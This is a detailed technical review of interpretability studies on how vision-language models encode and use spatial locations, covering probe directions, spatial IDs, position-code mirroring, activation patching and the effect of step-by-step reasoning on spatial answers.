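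The ordering directions still repaired about twice as many held-out failures as random directions did. With the best intervention strength for each photograph, accuracy was 82% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma, but these figures assume that all previously correct answers stay correct. When the researchers reran all 440 items at one fixed strength, Qwen's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%, with about 65 repairs and 17 new errors. Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because about 43 new errors offset most of its 47 repairs.

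It is also unclear whether the edit strengthens the layout at all. As the paper writes it, the formula adds the same vector to all tokens:

new token = old token + α × probe direction

Suppose a token on the left has a projection of −2 onto the direction and a token on the right has a projection of 2. Adding 6 to both gives 4 and 8, so the difference is still 4. Multiplying both by 3 would instead give −6 and 6, amplifying the difference to 12. Later layers rescale and combine the tokens, so a uniform shift can still change the answer, but it might do so by favouring one answer over the other rather than by amplifying the difference between the tokens.

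One transfer test adds to this doubt. Directions trained on left and right repaired 33.3% of Qwen2-VL-2B's above–below failures, almost as many as directions trained on above and below (35.2%). Random directions repaired at most 1.9%. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a common code for "first" and "second" on both axes. But an edit that shifted the answers in some general way would also work along the wrong axis. In Wang and Xu's experiment, pushing along the wrong axis, which served as a control, had little effect. The researchers note a related problem with Gemma's errors on "on" and "under" in the What'sUp photographs. The right answer was "on" in 53 of the 55 failures, so any push towards "on" would have repaired nearly all of them. Separate rates of repairs and new errors for each answer would show whether such a push explains the results.

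The edit is less likely to be simply pushing Qwen2-VL-2B towards one answer, because the model's accuracy rose on the full set. Directions from What'sUp repaired 48.1% of its left–right failures in COCO photographs, about as many as directions from COCO itself. For "in front of" and "behind", the edit repaired 14 of 20 held-out failures, while random directions repaired 6. These results are the best evidence so far that a weak layout signal causes errors, though they come from a small model. Qwen2-VL-7B made only 11 errors on 279 photographs, and the edit repaired 3 of them.

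### Mirroring the encoder's position code

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* compares two possible sources of left and right, the encoder's layout and the order of tokens in the language model. The encoder gives each patch a column number w between 0 and W − 1. The researchers replaced this number with its mirror image, W − 1 − w, without moving any pixels. They then compared the model's answer with the one it gave when they flipped the photograph itself. In a second condition, they mirrored the column positions that the language model assigns to its visual tokens.

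| Edit and question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder code, left–right | 95.4 | 93.9 | 88.5 |
| Encoder code, above–below | 5.1 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Language-model positions, left–right | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

*Answers changed by mirroring left and right, in per cent, from *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* The questions are those the model answered correctly both before and after a real flip of the photograph.*

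The first row is not very surprising. Apart from the position code, an encoder treats a patch almost the same way wherever it lies, so mirroring the code has nearly the same effect as rearranging the patches. It is more informative that the language model's answers usually match the encoder's layout, even though its visual tokens still arrive in their original order, which now contradicts that layout. Mirroring the order of the token columns in the language model changed at most about 3% of the left–right answers.

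The third row is weak evidence about Qwen2.5-VL because its language model barely distinguishes columns. Mirroring the columns rotates the model's queries and keys by at most 0.0062 radians. In InternVL3, mirroring rotates them much more, by 0.32 radians on average, and still changes few answers.

Some of the changed answers in the first row come from disturbing the code, not from reversing the objects' order. With only two options, disturbing the code can flip many answers by itself. Shifting the code by half the width of the image, which does not mirror it, flipped 78% to 84% of answers, but this shift often reverses the objects too. In a grid 24 columns wide, for example, it moves objects from columns 5 and 20 to columns 17 and 8. Randomly rearranging the columns gives a better comparison. Rearrangements that reversed the order of the two objects flipped 19 to 31 percentage points more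 answers than those that kept it, so the answer does depend on the objects' order in the code.

The effect is concentrated in a few of the encoder's layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 4 of the encoder's 32 layers let patches attend across the whole image, while the others limit attention to small windows. Mirroring the code in those four layers changed as many answers as mirroring it in all 32. The last of the four alone accounted for most of the effect, while mirroring the code in all 28 windowed layers together changed only 6.7% of the answers. Since every layer applies the code anew, this test identifies the layers whose codes affect the answer, but not the layer where the order first appears.

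When the researchers removed the encoder's column code, left–right accuracy fell to between 48% and 50%, the level of guessing, in the three models they tested this way. The models still answered a few dozen questions correctly both before and after a real flip. On these questions, reversing the tokens' positions and order in the language model changed about 30% of the answers, so position and order may provide a weak backup. Together with the modest scores after Cui and colleagues' ablation, this suggests that the language model can do little to replace the encoder's signal.

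A model can depend on the encoder's code and still make most of its errors outside the encoder. The study also swapped parts between Qwen2.5-VL-3B and SpatialLadder, a version of it with extra training on spatial tasks. SpatialLadder's language model kept the whole gain in accuracy when paired with the original encoder, while its encoder paired with the original language model did 4.1 points worse than the original model. In this case, the improvement came from how the language model used an unchanged visual signal, though this is a single case and the two halves may fit each other poorly after separate training.

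### On the object or all around it

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* seems to contradict the finding that the signal is spread over the background, although the two studies made quite different edits. In the 2025 version, Assouel and colleagues swapped the position information of two objects in Qwen2-VL-7B by editing only the patches those objects covered, and the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. Cui and colleagues swapped only the squares' tokens in the same model, with no reliable effect.

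| | Assouel and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they changed | Keys only, by adding the average difference between two places | Whole vectors, by copying them from another image |
| Layers | 21 to 28 together | Visual embeddings or one layer at a time |
| Images | Four objects in a two-by-two grid | Three objects in a row or column |
| Question | The colour of a named shape | The colour of the square beside a named one |
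| Effect on object tokens alone | 93–99% successful | No reliable change |

*Two edits of object tokens in Qwen2-VL-7B.*

The number of layers edited probably matters most. If a researcher changes the squares' vectors at only one layer, attention in the next layers can restore the old layout from unedited background tokens. Editing all the late layers prevents this. Editing the keys can also redirect the final lookup, even if the original layout remains everywhere else.

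The questions also require different steps. A model can give the colour of a named shape once it has found that object and read its colour, but to find the square to the left of another, it has to relate two positions. The coordinates in the surrounding tokens may help with that.

Both findings can therefore be true if the encoder supplies a layout that extends over the background, the language model's middle layers attach a more compact code to each object, and the late retrieval heads use that code. Assouel and colleagues found their key edit much less effective before layer 21, which fits this sequence. The ablation result also fits, since after the ablation the squares' tokens alone could change the answer in layers 11 to 20. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* also assumes a local step, in which the object's word attends mainly to the object's own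 patch.

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh claim broader support for a distributed code. In *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026), they corrupted an image, restored one visual token at one layer, and measured how much of the lost similarity between image and text came back:

Γ = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

They then compared Γ with how much the token's patch overlaps a box around the target object. The correlation was 0.062 in CLIP and ranged from −0.02 to 0.09 in several larger models. They conclude that the most influential tokens often lie outside the target.

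The overlap measure makes this hard to judge. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover, so a patch inside a box the size of 20 patches has an overlap of only 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues give the example of an influential token with an overlap of 0.049, but that token could well lie entirely on the target. Some other influential tokens had no overlap at all. The experiment also provides little evidence about the ordering signal, because the experiment's score measures how well a description fits the image, not whether the model distinguishes left from right.

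Evidence for the local side comes from a different task, drawing a box around an object. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* tested two LLaVA models and InternVL3.5-8B on this task. Replacing the object's tokens with an average visual token reduced accuracy from 35–73% to 6–11%, while replacing the same number of random tokens had little effect. This is limited evidence about position, because a model can't locate an object that is no longer visible to it, and the models also became much worse at naming the objects.

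In another experiment, the researchers copied random tokens from the object into the places around it, and the predicted box grew to match. The copies came from other parts of the object, so the box evidently followed the tokens' new places in the sequence. A linear probe could read little about a token's exact place from the encoder's final layers, but much more from the early and middle layers of the language model. The researchers concluded that the language model rebuilds positions itself.

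That conclusion doesn't hold for every model. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* reports that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring only the encoder's code produced the flipped image's box in 57% of cases, while mirroring the language model's positions did so in 4%. The copying experiment also extended the object by only one or two places on each side, so it tested where the object's edges are, not which of two objects comes first. A model could take the rough layout from its encoder and an object's exact edges from the token sequence.

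One experiment could easily settle the dispute between the two Qwen2-VL-7B studies. Using the row of three squares, researchers could edit the keys in layers 21 to 28, once for the squares alone and once for the background strips alone. If only the edit to the squares changed the answer, the final lookup would be local, even though the layout it depends on came from the whole image.

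## Location vectors attached to object words

To decide whether a dog is left or right of a cat, a model has to combine the layout of the image with the words of the question. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues propose that the model adds a location vector, called a spatial ID, to the activation at each word that names an object. Later layers can then compare the locations at "dog" and "cat". If one of these vectors is wrong, the model could confuse left and right even if its encoder represented the layout correctly.

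### The mirror swap

To find out which tokens carry the locations, Kang and colleagues ran a model on a COCO photograph and on its mirror image, with the same question. At one layer they replaced some of the activations in the first run with those from the second, then measured how far the answer moved:

belief shift = (P(original) − P(patched)) / (P(original) − P(mirrored))

Here P is the probability of the answer that is correct for the original photograph. If P is 0.9 for the original, 0.1 for the mirror image and 0.3 for the patched run, the belief shift is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

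Replacing all the visual tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded in later ones. Replacing all the text tokens showed the opposite pattern. Replacing only the object words changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers, which matches the order that Song and colleagues found in synthetic scenes. Replacing an equal number of other words had much less effect.

The researchers also ran a control by recolouring the photograph instead of mirroring it. The belief shift ranged from about −20 to 20, which they interpreted as noise. But recolouring hardly changes a left–right answer, so the denominator of the belief shift is close to zero. If P falls from 0.90 to 0.89 after recolouring and the patched run gives 0.80, the belief shift is 10. The control is therefore weak evidence about the swap, and the comparison with other words is more useful.

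### From object words to a grid of places

To extract the location vectors, Kang and colleagues placed pairs of rendered objects on random backgrounds, in the cells of a four-by-four grid. For each object, they subtracted the word's average activation over all 16 cells from its average at one cell. They then averaged the result over objects:

ID(cell) = mean over objects of [h(object, cell) − mean of h(object) over all cells]

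Suppose there are two cells, and the activation at "dog" is (3, 7) when the dog is on the left and (5, 7) when it is on the right. Subtracting the mean, (4, 7), leaves (−1, 0) for left and (1, 0) for right. If the same subtraction for "cup" leaves (−1.2, 0) and (1.2, 0), averaging over the two words gives the spatial IDs (−1.1, 0) and (1.1, 0). Subtracting each word's mean removes the word's meaning, so the spatial IDs contain only what depends on location.

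The average difference between columns gives a horizontal axis, and the average difference between rows gives a vertical one. In the middle layers of the 11 models examined, the 16 spatial IDs form a rough four-by-four grid along these axes. The activation at the word "left" lies closer to the leftmost IDs, and the activation at "right" lies closer to the rightmost. In some models the two axes are strongly correlated, so these models may partly mix up horizontal and vertical positions.

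The grid could come from a code for fixed places in the image or from one that records only where the objects are relative to each other. The images cover every arrangement of two objects in the 16 cells. Suppose the word's vector encodes only whether its object is to the left of the other one (−1), in the same column (0) or to the right (1). For an object in the first column, the other object is further right in 12 of its 15 possible cells and in the same column in 3, so the average is −0.8. The averages for the four columns are −0.8, −0.27, 0.27 and 0.8, which are evenly spaced. The grid is therefore compatible with the relative position IDs that Assouel and colleagues found in Qwen models.

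Kang and colleagues also sketch how attention could write a spatial ID. They assume that each visual token is the sum of a content part and a position code, and that the word "dog" attends almost entirely to the dog's patch. An attention head then copies a linear transformation of that patch to the word. Subtracting the mean over all cells removes the content, which leaves

ID(cell) ≈ M × (position code of the cell − mean position code)

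where M is a matrix that is the same for every object. To check this, they fitted a linear map from the position codes to the spatial IDs. With three dimensions of the position code, the map explained 85% of the variance in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 87% in LLaMA-3.2-VL-11B and 90% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With two, it explained 46% to 61%. They measured the fit on the same IDs they used to make it, and many codes that change smoothly across the image might fit about as well. The sketch is a plausible account of the origin of spatial IDs, and the researchers themselves call it highly simplified.

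### Reversing left and right

If the model uses spatial IDs, changing them should change its answer. The researchers added the ID of a new cell to an object word and subtracted the ID of the cell on the opposite side:

h′ = h + ID(new cell) − ID(mirror cell)

They tested this on COCO-spatial in 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The edit reversed which of "left" and "right" was more probable in a median of 64.6% of cases, compared with 29.5% for noise. Both the preprint and the published conference version give 64.6% in the text and 64.4% in a caption. The conference version also reports an average of 43.6% above chance, although the two medians are only about 35 points apart. This may not be an error, because an average of differences can differ from the difference between two medians.

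Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's activation, arguing that subtracting the opposite ID keeps the total length about the same. But the two IDs point in roughly opposite horizontal directions, so subtracting one from the other makes the edit longer. In a perfectly square grid, moving an object to an edge column would add a vector 7 to 9.5 times as long as the original activation. The size of these edits is probably why even noise reversed almost three answers in ten.

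The comparison with noise also favours the spatial IDs because, for each model, the researchers reported the three layers where the IDs worked best and measured the noise at those same layers. They gave the noise vectors the same length as the IDs, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the noise edit combined two vectors, as the ID edit did. If it used only one, it was smaller than the ID edit.

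A separate test in four models has better controls. The researchers extracted IDs from either the object words or the words "left" and "right" in the question, then added them at either set of words.

| Model | Object IDs at object words | Object IDs at "left" and "right" | "Left" and "right" IDs at object words | "Left" and "right" IDs at "left" and "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3B | 81.2 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 18.8 |
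| Qwen, 7B | 72.4 | 48.0 | 38.8 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA, 7B | 46.3 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA, 13B | 48.3 | 15.3 | 19.4 | 8.2 |

*Success of steering in per cent, from Kang and colleagues.*

Adding object IDs at object words had the largest effect in all four models, but in the Qwen models, adding them at the wrong words still worked in nearly half of cases. In Wang and Xu's experiment, which used much smaller vectors, the wrong word had no more effect than a random vector. The wrong-axis control gave a clearer result. In LLaVA, horizontal IDs did not change answers about "above" and "below", and vertical IDs did not change answers about "left" and "right".

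### Near, far and in between

Even a precise edit might only make the word "right" more likely, so the same researchers also asked other questions about the steered object. Moving its ID to the right made "far" more likely and "near" less likely when the other object was on the left, and had the opposite effect when the other object was on the right. An edit that always favoured the same word could not produce both results.

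The researchers also asked the model whether an object was between two others. Moving the object's spatial ID towards the space between the other two made "yes" more likely. Like Shih and colleagues' edits to the state of a text model, these results suggest that the model computes from the altered value. These results are the paper's best evidence that spatial IDs work as locations, though the researchers report changes in log probability but not how many answers changed.

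A colour experiment extends the idea to binding, using two images with the same objects in the same places but with the colours exchanged. In one example, swapping the activations at "backpack" between the two runs had no effect, as expected if that word holds the backpack's location, which was the same in both images. Swapping the activations at the colour words in the middle layers changed the answer. Across 100 images, colour words again mattered much more than other words.

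Kang and colleagues conclude that each colour word holds the location of its colour, which the model matches to the object's location. But the word could instead hold the identity of the object with that colour. A further test could move the objects while keeping their colours, then copy the colour words' activations from that run into the original one. The model should then give the wrong colour only if the words hold locations.

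### Relations are read out through the question

Some visual questions do not depend on the question's words in this way. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two images with different answers to the same question. At every layer, they copied all the text tokens except the last from the second run into the first. The text tokens then carried information from the second image and the visual tokens from the first, so the answer showed which of them the last token had used.

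| Task | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Give the relation between two objects | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Give the place of one object | 0.0 | 89.9 |

*Answers that followed the text tokens, in per cent, from Salazar and colleagues.*

To answer a question about a relation between objects, the model moves information from the visual tokens to the question tokens in the middle layers. After that, changing the visual tokens no longer affects the answer. When the model names an object, the last token takes information directly from the visual tokens. Salazar and colleagues replicated their key findings in LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL models of up to 32 billion parameters.

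A model could therefore name two objects correctly and still misplace them, because the names and the relation reach the answer by different routes. The route can also change within a task. The model took a shape's position directly from the image when the image was synthetic and showed only that shape, but it used the question when the image was a photograph. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs contain other objects, so the model first has to find the one in the question. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object naming towards the text route.

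The researchers used only image pairs that the model answered correctly, so these results do not show where errors arise. They do give another example of a backup mechanism, because when the researchers blocked the direct route, the model used the question's tokens instead and still performed well.

The location at the object word apparently doesn't have to be precise. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL need only rough positions for the two objects, not exact bounding boxes. It also reports that the positions become readable before the relation between the objects does, and that a small set of attention heads accounts for much of the effect.

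*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* suggests that the encoder's position code shapes the visual tokens and that the language model carries the result to the answer. It did not test this whole chain, but Song and colleagues tested the later part. They replaced all the visual tokens with those from an image with the two objects swapped. The vectors at the object words shifted towards the new layout, and the answer flipped in 51% to 69% of cases, depending on the model and averaged over all layers. When they replaced only the objects' tokens and the rows or columns around them, the answer flipped in 5% to 34% of cases.

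They then swapped the location vectors directly at the two object words. At the best layer, this flipped 75.0% of answers in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, 93.8% in InternVL3.5-8B and 87.5% in Pixtral-12B. Random vectors of equal length and vectors from shuffled location labels had much weaker effects. Together, the two experiments support the idea that location information passes from the visual tokens through the object words to the answer.

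### Locations without an image

Song and colleagues found the same kind of vector when they replaced the scenes with written descriptions, such as a list of shapes from left to right. Swapping the location vectors flipped 53.6% to 87.0% of answers in the VLMs, and 46.4% to 65.1% in the language models the VLMs were built on. Language models evidently learn to attach locations to object names before any visual training.

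In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) found directions for spatial relations in a text-only Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A written description has no image patches, so the position code of a patch can't be the only source of spatial IDs. Visual training may teach the model to feed image positions into a mechanism the language model already has, but neither study tested this.

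### Height and depth

Spatial IDs lie on a two-axis grid with no axis for depth. Kang and colleagues found that raising an object's spatial ID in LLaVA-1.5-7B made "above" and "in front" more likely and "behind" less likely. They conclude that LLaVA represents space in two dimensions and uses height to judge depth.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this link. Its steering result and a figure caption pair "above" with "front", while one sentence about the word vectors pairs "above" with "behind". The pairing with "front" is odd, because more distant things on a floor or a street usually appear higher in the image, so a model that guesses depth from height should connect "above" with "behind". Either way, height and depth are not independent in this model, which could explain some of its mistakes about depth. The researchers did not test whether separating the two would remove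 those mistakes.

Part of the weakness may come from language. In a late layer of the Llama model that Tehenan and colleagues studied, the vectors for "left" and "right" were almost exact opposites, with an alignment of 0.96 out of 1. The alignment was 0.45 for "above" and "below", and only 0.11 for "in front" and "behind". When the researchers kept only the three main dimensions of variation, the alignment for "in front" and "behind" rose to nearly 1, so the model does encode that contrast, but less clearly than left and right.

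### Diagnosing errors in LLaVA and LLaMA

Kang and colleagues tried to trace the causes of left-right errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-VL-11B. They projected the activations at the two object words onto the horizontal axis and compared the distance between the projected positions with the true distance. In both models, the projected distance differed more from the true distance when the answer was wrong. The researchers conclude that faulty spatial IDs led to the errors and that the later steps used those IDs correctly.

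This is only a correlation, and the distributions for right and wrong answers overlap. The paper does not report how many wrong answers came with a reversed order. An ID can also deviate from the truth by placing the objects in the right order but too close together.

To find out why the IDs were wrong, the researchers blurred the object in the photograph, or one of four other regions. Their measure simplifies to

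sensitivity = lowest P(correct) with another region blurred − P(correct) with the object blurred

In LLaVA, this value was lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so the researchers think its encoder gets the object's location wrong. In LLaMA there was no such difference, so they suspect the errors arise in the step that joins image and text.

A fault after the encoder could also produce the LLaVA result. Suppose the encoder locates the object correctly, but the language model then reverses left and right, so that P(correct) is 0.2. Blurring another region changes nothing. Blurring the object removes the information the language model was misusing, and P(correct) rises to 0.5. The sensitivity is then 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, even though the encoder located the object correctly. For a correct answer with P(correct) at 0.8, the sensitivity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The blurring test therefore can't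 show that the fault is in the encoder.

The paper comes closest to correcting the models' errors in its appendix, where Kang and colleagues added the correct spatial IDs to the object words in tests on synthetic images. This raised LLaVA's accuracy by 13.4% in layer 1 and LLaMA's by about 1% in the middle layers. The main steering experiment doesn't show whether steering corrects errors, because it aimed to reverse the model's original answer and pooled cases where that answer was right with cases where it was wrong. In one illustrated example, though, steering corrects a wrong answer.

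Adding the correct ID has the same problem as replacing the position IDs, because it gives the model the answer. It also can't distinguish a poor encoder from a poor transfer to the words, since it bypasses both. Two results fit the diagnosis badly. In LLaVA, adding correct IDs in the middle layers had little effect, although steering was otherwise most effective there. LLaMA, whose supposed weakness is the transfer to the words, gained almost nothing when the researchers did that step for it, which they attribute to its higher starting accuracy.

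### Training with correct locations

Kang and colleagues also used spatial IDs to train a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on synthetic images. They added a second training objective that rewarded the model when the location vector at the object word pointed in the same direction as the correct spatial ID. They trained only parts of the last six blocks of the vision encoder. After 3,200 steps, accuracy on COCO-spatial rose from 77% to 91%, compared with 85% for a version trained without the extra objective.

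The model therefore made fewer errors on photographs after learning better locations from synthetic scenes. But the extra objective also gave it more to learn from. The ordinary training loss fell below 0.01 by step 1,600 in both versions, so the control had little left to learn, while the other version still received feedback on every object's location. Training the encoder to report the same coordinates without spatial IDs would show whether the gain depends on them. The paper's text also suggests that both versions peak at around 90%, so the objective may mainly speed up learning.

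### Who is left of whom

To answer a question about a spatial relation, the model has to track both where the objects are and what role each one plays. The target is the object the question is about, and the reference is the object it is compared with. "Is the square left of the circle?" and "Is the circle left of the square?" involve the same two locations but have opposite answers. If the model confuses the target with the reference, it will reverse left and right even with perfect spatial IDs.

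Song and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes whether an object is the target or the reference. They took the activation at an object's name when it was the target, subtracted the activation at the same name when it was the reference, and averaged the difference over many scenes. They used two wordings, one naming the target first and the other the reference, so that the effect of word order would cancel out. Subtracting this direction at the target and adding it at the reference weakened the model's preference for the correct answer more than random vectors of equal length did.

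The researchers then did the opposite and strengthened the role at each object's name. This edit depends only on the wording of the question, not on the objects' locations or the correct answer, so it avoids the main problem with adding correct spatial IDs. They chose the layer and strength on synthetic scenes and kept both fixed for the photographs.

| Model | What'sUp, single questions | What'sUp, both roles | COCO-spatial, single questions | COCO-spatial, both roles |
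|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 82.2 → 84.0 | 70.6 → 73.9 | 93.2 → 94.5 | 87.7 → 91.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.3 → 97.4 | 96.1 → 96.6 | 97.0 → 97.0 | 93.9 → 94.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.5 → 85.0 | 69.1 → 72.3 | 90.2 → 91.8 | 81.4 → 83.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent before and after steering, from Song and colleagues. "Both roles" requires correct answers to a question and its reversed version. The What'sUp photographs are those with a table or chair.*

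The edit repaired naturally occurring errors, as Cui and colleagues did with the encoder's ordering signal, but the effect was small. In LLaVA and Pixtral, it removed between a tenth and a fifth of the errors on single questions. InternVL improved very little, partly because it had few errors left to fix. The figures are net, so they don't show how many correct answers the edit broke. The benchmark results also lack a random-direction control.

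The gains were often larger for written scenes. On descriptions of the COCO photographs, InternVL's language model answered 62.4% of question pairs correctly, up from 49.2%. Models may therefore confuse roles mainly because they handle the question's language poorly, a weakness that matters less when the model is given the image.

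## Locations that are encoded but do not reach the answer

A model could encode the dog's location correctly, keep track of which object the question is about, and still answer wrongly because the location has too little effect on the final choice. If so, the fault would lie in the last steps, where the model turns what it has encoded into a word or letter, and more accurate spatial IDs would not help much.

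Average accuracy over all items can't show how often a model answers wrongly despite encoding the correct location, so the evidence has to come from the wrong answers. Suppose a probe reads the correct location in 85% of cases and the model answers 80% correctly. The probe's failures could all be among the model's wrong answers, and the probe would then find the correct location in only a quarter of them.

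### Direction patching in ten models

To find out where in the network a location starts to affect the answer, Wang and Xu asked ten open-weight models which quadrant of a photograph an object was in. Each question had four lettered options. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the object's name separately for each quadrant. Direction patching uses the difference between two of these averages, or centroids:

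h′ = h + α(C(new quadrant) − C(true quadrant))

Kang and colleagues subtracted each word's own average when they built spatial IDs, but this formula omits that step. With at most 40 examples per centroid, some of the difference between centroids may therefore come from the words rather than the places.

| Model | Layer with largest effect | Letter only | Step by step | Describe the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
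| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 of 28 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 32 of 64 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 16 of 28 | 16.8 | 0.6 | 10.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 12 of 32 | 16.8 | 4.2 | 15.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 16 of 28 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 24 of 48 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 12 of 34 | 17.8 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 20 of 48 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 of 62 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
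| Janus-Pro-7B | 12 of 30 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 40.3 |

*Flip rate above that of a random vector, in percentage points, at the best layer for each of three prompts, from Wang and Xu. The layers listed are for the letter-only prompt.*

When the models had to answer with only a letter, patching changed answers in all ten. It had almost no effect in the earliest layers and the largest effect in the middle ones. Wang and Xu conclude that models encode a location well before they use it.

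Part of this delay has a simpler explanation. At the input, the vector at "dog" is the same wherever the dog is, because attention has not yet brought in anything from the image, so the centroids there contain no locations to patch. The delay is also shorter on a second set of photographs, from GQA, where all four models with published layer-by-layer results already showed an effect of about 8 points at layer 4.

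These results show that the location encoded at the object's name influences the answer on average. Wang and Xu steered encoded locations towards wrong quadrants, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. They did not check whether the model had encoded the right location when it answered wrongly without steering.

### "Let's think step by step"

In eight of the ten models, adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the effect at the object's name to less than one point. Asking the model to describe where it saw the object preserved the effect. Wang and Xu interpret this to mean that abstract reasoning in text prevents the location from influencing the answer, whereas visual description does not.

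However, both visual prompts also end by asking for only the letter, while the step-by-step prompt does not. The experiment compares the logits of A, B, C and D at the first token after the prompt. After "Let's think step by step", that token would normally begin an explanation, so the comparison may reveal little about the eventual answer. A might even have the highest logit simply because "A" can begin an English sentence. The comparison would be fairer if the step-by-step prompt also ended by asking for only the letter.

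Wang and Xu let three models write their reasoning, stopped each one just before the answer letter, and measured the effect of the patch there. At layer 16, LLaVA's flip rate above control rose from close to zero at the first token to 12.5 points just before the answer letter. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 12.0 to 1.1 points, and InternVL3-8B's stayed near zero. The measurement at the first token is therefore a poor predictor of the patch's effect when the model answers.

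Patching lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points in LLaVA, InternVL3-14B and Gemma-3-12B even when the models could write up to 128 tokens and reason step by step. This is further evidence that the encoded location can still have some effect on the answer. The false location may have reached the answer through the reasoning.

Accuracy is harder to interpret. Without patching, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 74.2% with the letter-only prompt and 20.0% with the step-by-step prompt, below the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the drop probably comes from unfinished answers, since more than a third of the model's outputs in a related test with the same token limit contained no readable answer.

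Adding the same direction at the last token of the prompt can also change the answer. On the GQA photographs, doing so in layer 20 of InternVL3-8B raised the flip rate by 45.5 points with the letter-only prompt. With the step-by-step prompt, the largest increase at that token was 14.8 points. The effect was weak or absent in several other models. The last token is also closer to the output, so adding the direction there may make a letter more likely without changing the location from which the model computes its answer.

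Wang and Xu then looked for attention heads that might block the location. In InternVL3-8B, removing one late head raised the patch's effect by 6.3 points with the step-by-step prompt and by only 0.7 with the letter-only prompt. But the step-by-step effect was already 9.5 points before they removed the head, unlike in their main experiment on the same model, where the effect was exactly zero. This inconsistency makes it difficult to conclude that the head blocks the location. In a similar search of LLaVA, they found no comparable head.

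### A higher logit without a new answer

The logit gain of 0.42 with no additional flips, mentioned earlier, comes from InternVL3-8B with the step-by-step prompt. If the leading letter's logit stays at 5.0, a gain of 0.42 makes the intended letter the answer when it starts at 4.8, but leaves it far behind when it starts at 3.0. The measure also doesn't account for any simultaneous rise in the other letters' logits.

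A larger logit gain does not necessarily mean that the location has more influence on the answer. On left–right questions about COCO photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's logit gain was 1.04 with the step-by-step prompt and 0.34 with the letter-only prompt, but its flip rate exceeded the control rate by nearly the same amount, 22 and 21 points respectively.

In Janus, a 7-billion-parameter model, patching at the object's name raised the flip rate by 40.3 points when the prompt asked the model to describe the object's place. This was the largest increase at that word in any of the models. But the patch did not lower Janus's accuracy when it generated text, which stayed at 50.0% with the letter-only prompt and rose from 57.5% to 60.3% with the descriptive one. Wang and Xu suggest that Janus generates text through a pathway their method does not reach.

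The choice of layer may explain at least part of this. The text-generation test patched layer 16, but on the GQA photographs, the letter-only effect in Janus was 31.5 points at layer 12 and only 0.2 at layer 16, so the patch may have come too late. This explanation is less certain for the descriptive prompt, whose effect may peak at another layer.

### When the model's own sentence replaces the image

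Reasoning can also change what the model bases its answer on. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) compared immediate answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning, mainly on questions about which of two objects is in front. On the main set of 2,850 questions, reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised that of one.

Neither the length of the text nor poorer access to the image explains these losses. When Zhang replaced the reasoning with neutral filler and put the answer in a new turn, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of the accuracy for immediate answers. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points.

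The content of the reasoning had a much larger effect. Zhang collected 3,014 cases in which seven open models answered correctly when answering immediately but wrongly after reasoning. In 57% of them, the last relation the model wrote was false. In another 24%, that relation was true but the model chose the wrong answer. The remaining cases contained no explicit relation.

To test whether the models still used the image after writing a relation, Zhang kept each model's text, removed its conclusion, and replaced the photograph with its mirror image. The measure was

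image effect = P(original answer | original image) − P(original answer | mirror image)

The "original answer" is the one that is correct for the original image. When models answered immediately, the effect averaged 69.6 points across seven open models. With the text fixed, it fell to 3.4 points, so the answers mostly followed the text instead of the image. The original image did not lead a model to correct a false written relation in any of 125 cases.

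Attention experiments gave a similar result. When Zhang blocked every text token from attending to the image, 27% to 54% of immediate answers changed, but only 2% to 9% of answers given after reasoning did. Blocking attention to the last relation written in the reasoning changed 10% to 24% of those later answers. The model may already be relying on a location it has written down, which could also explain why patching the object's name just before the answer can have little effect.

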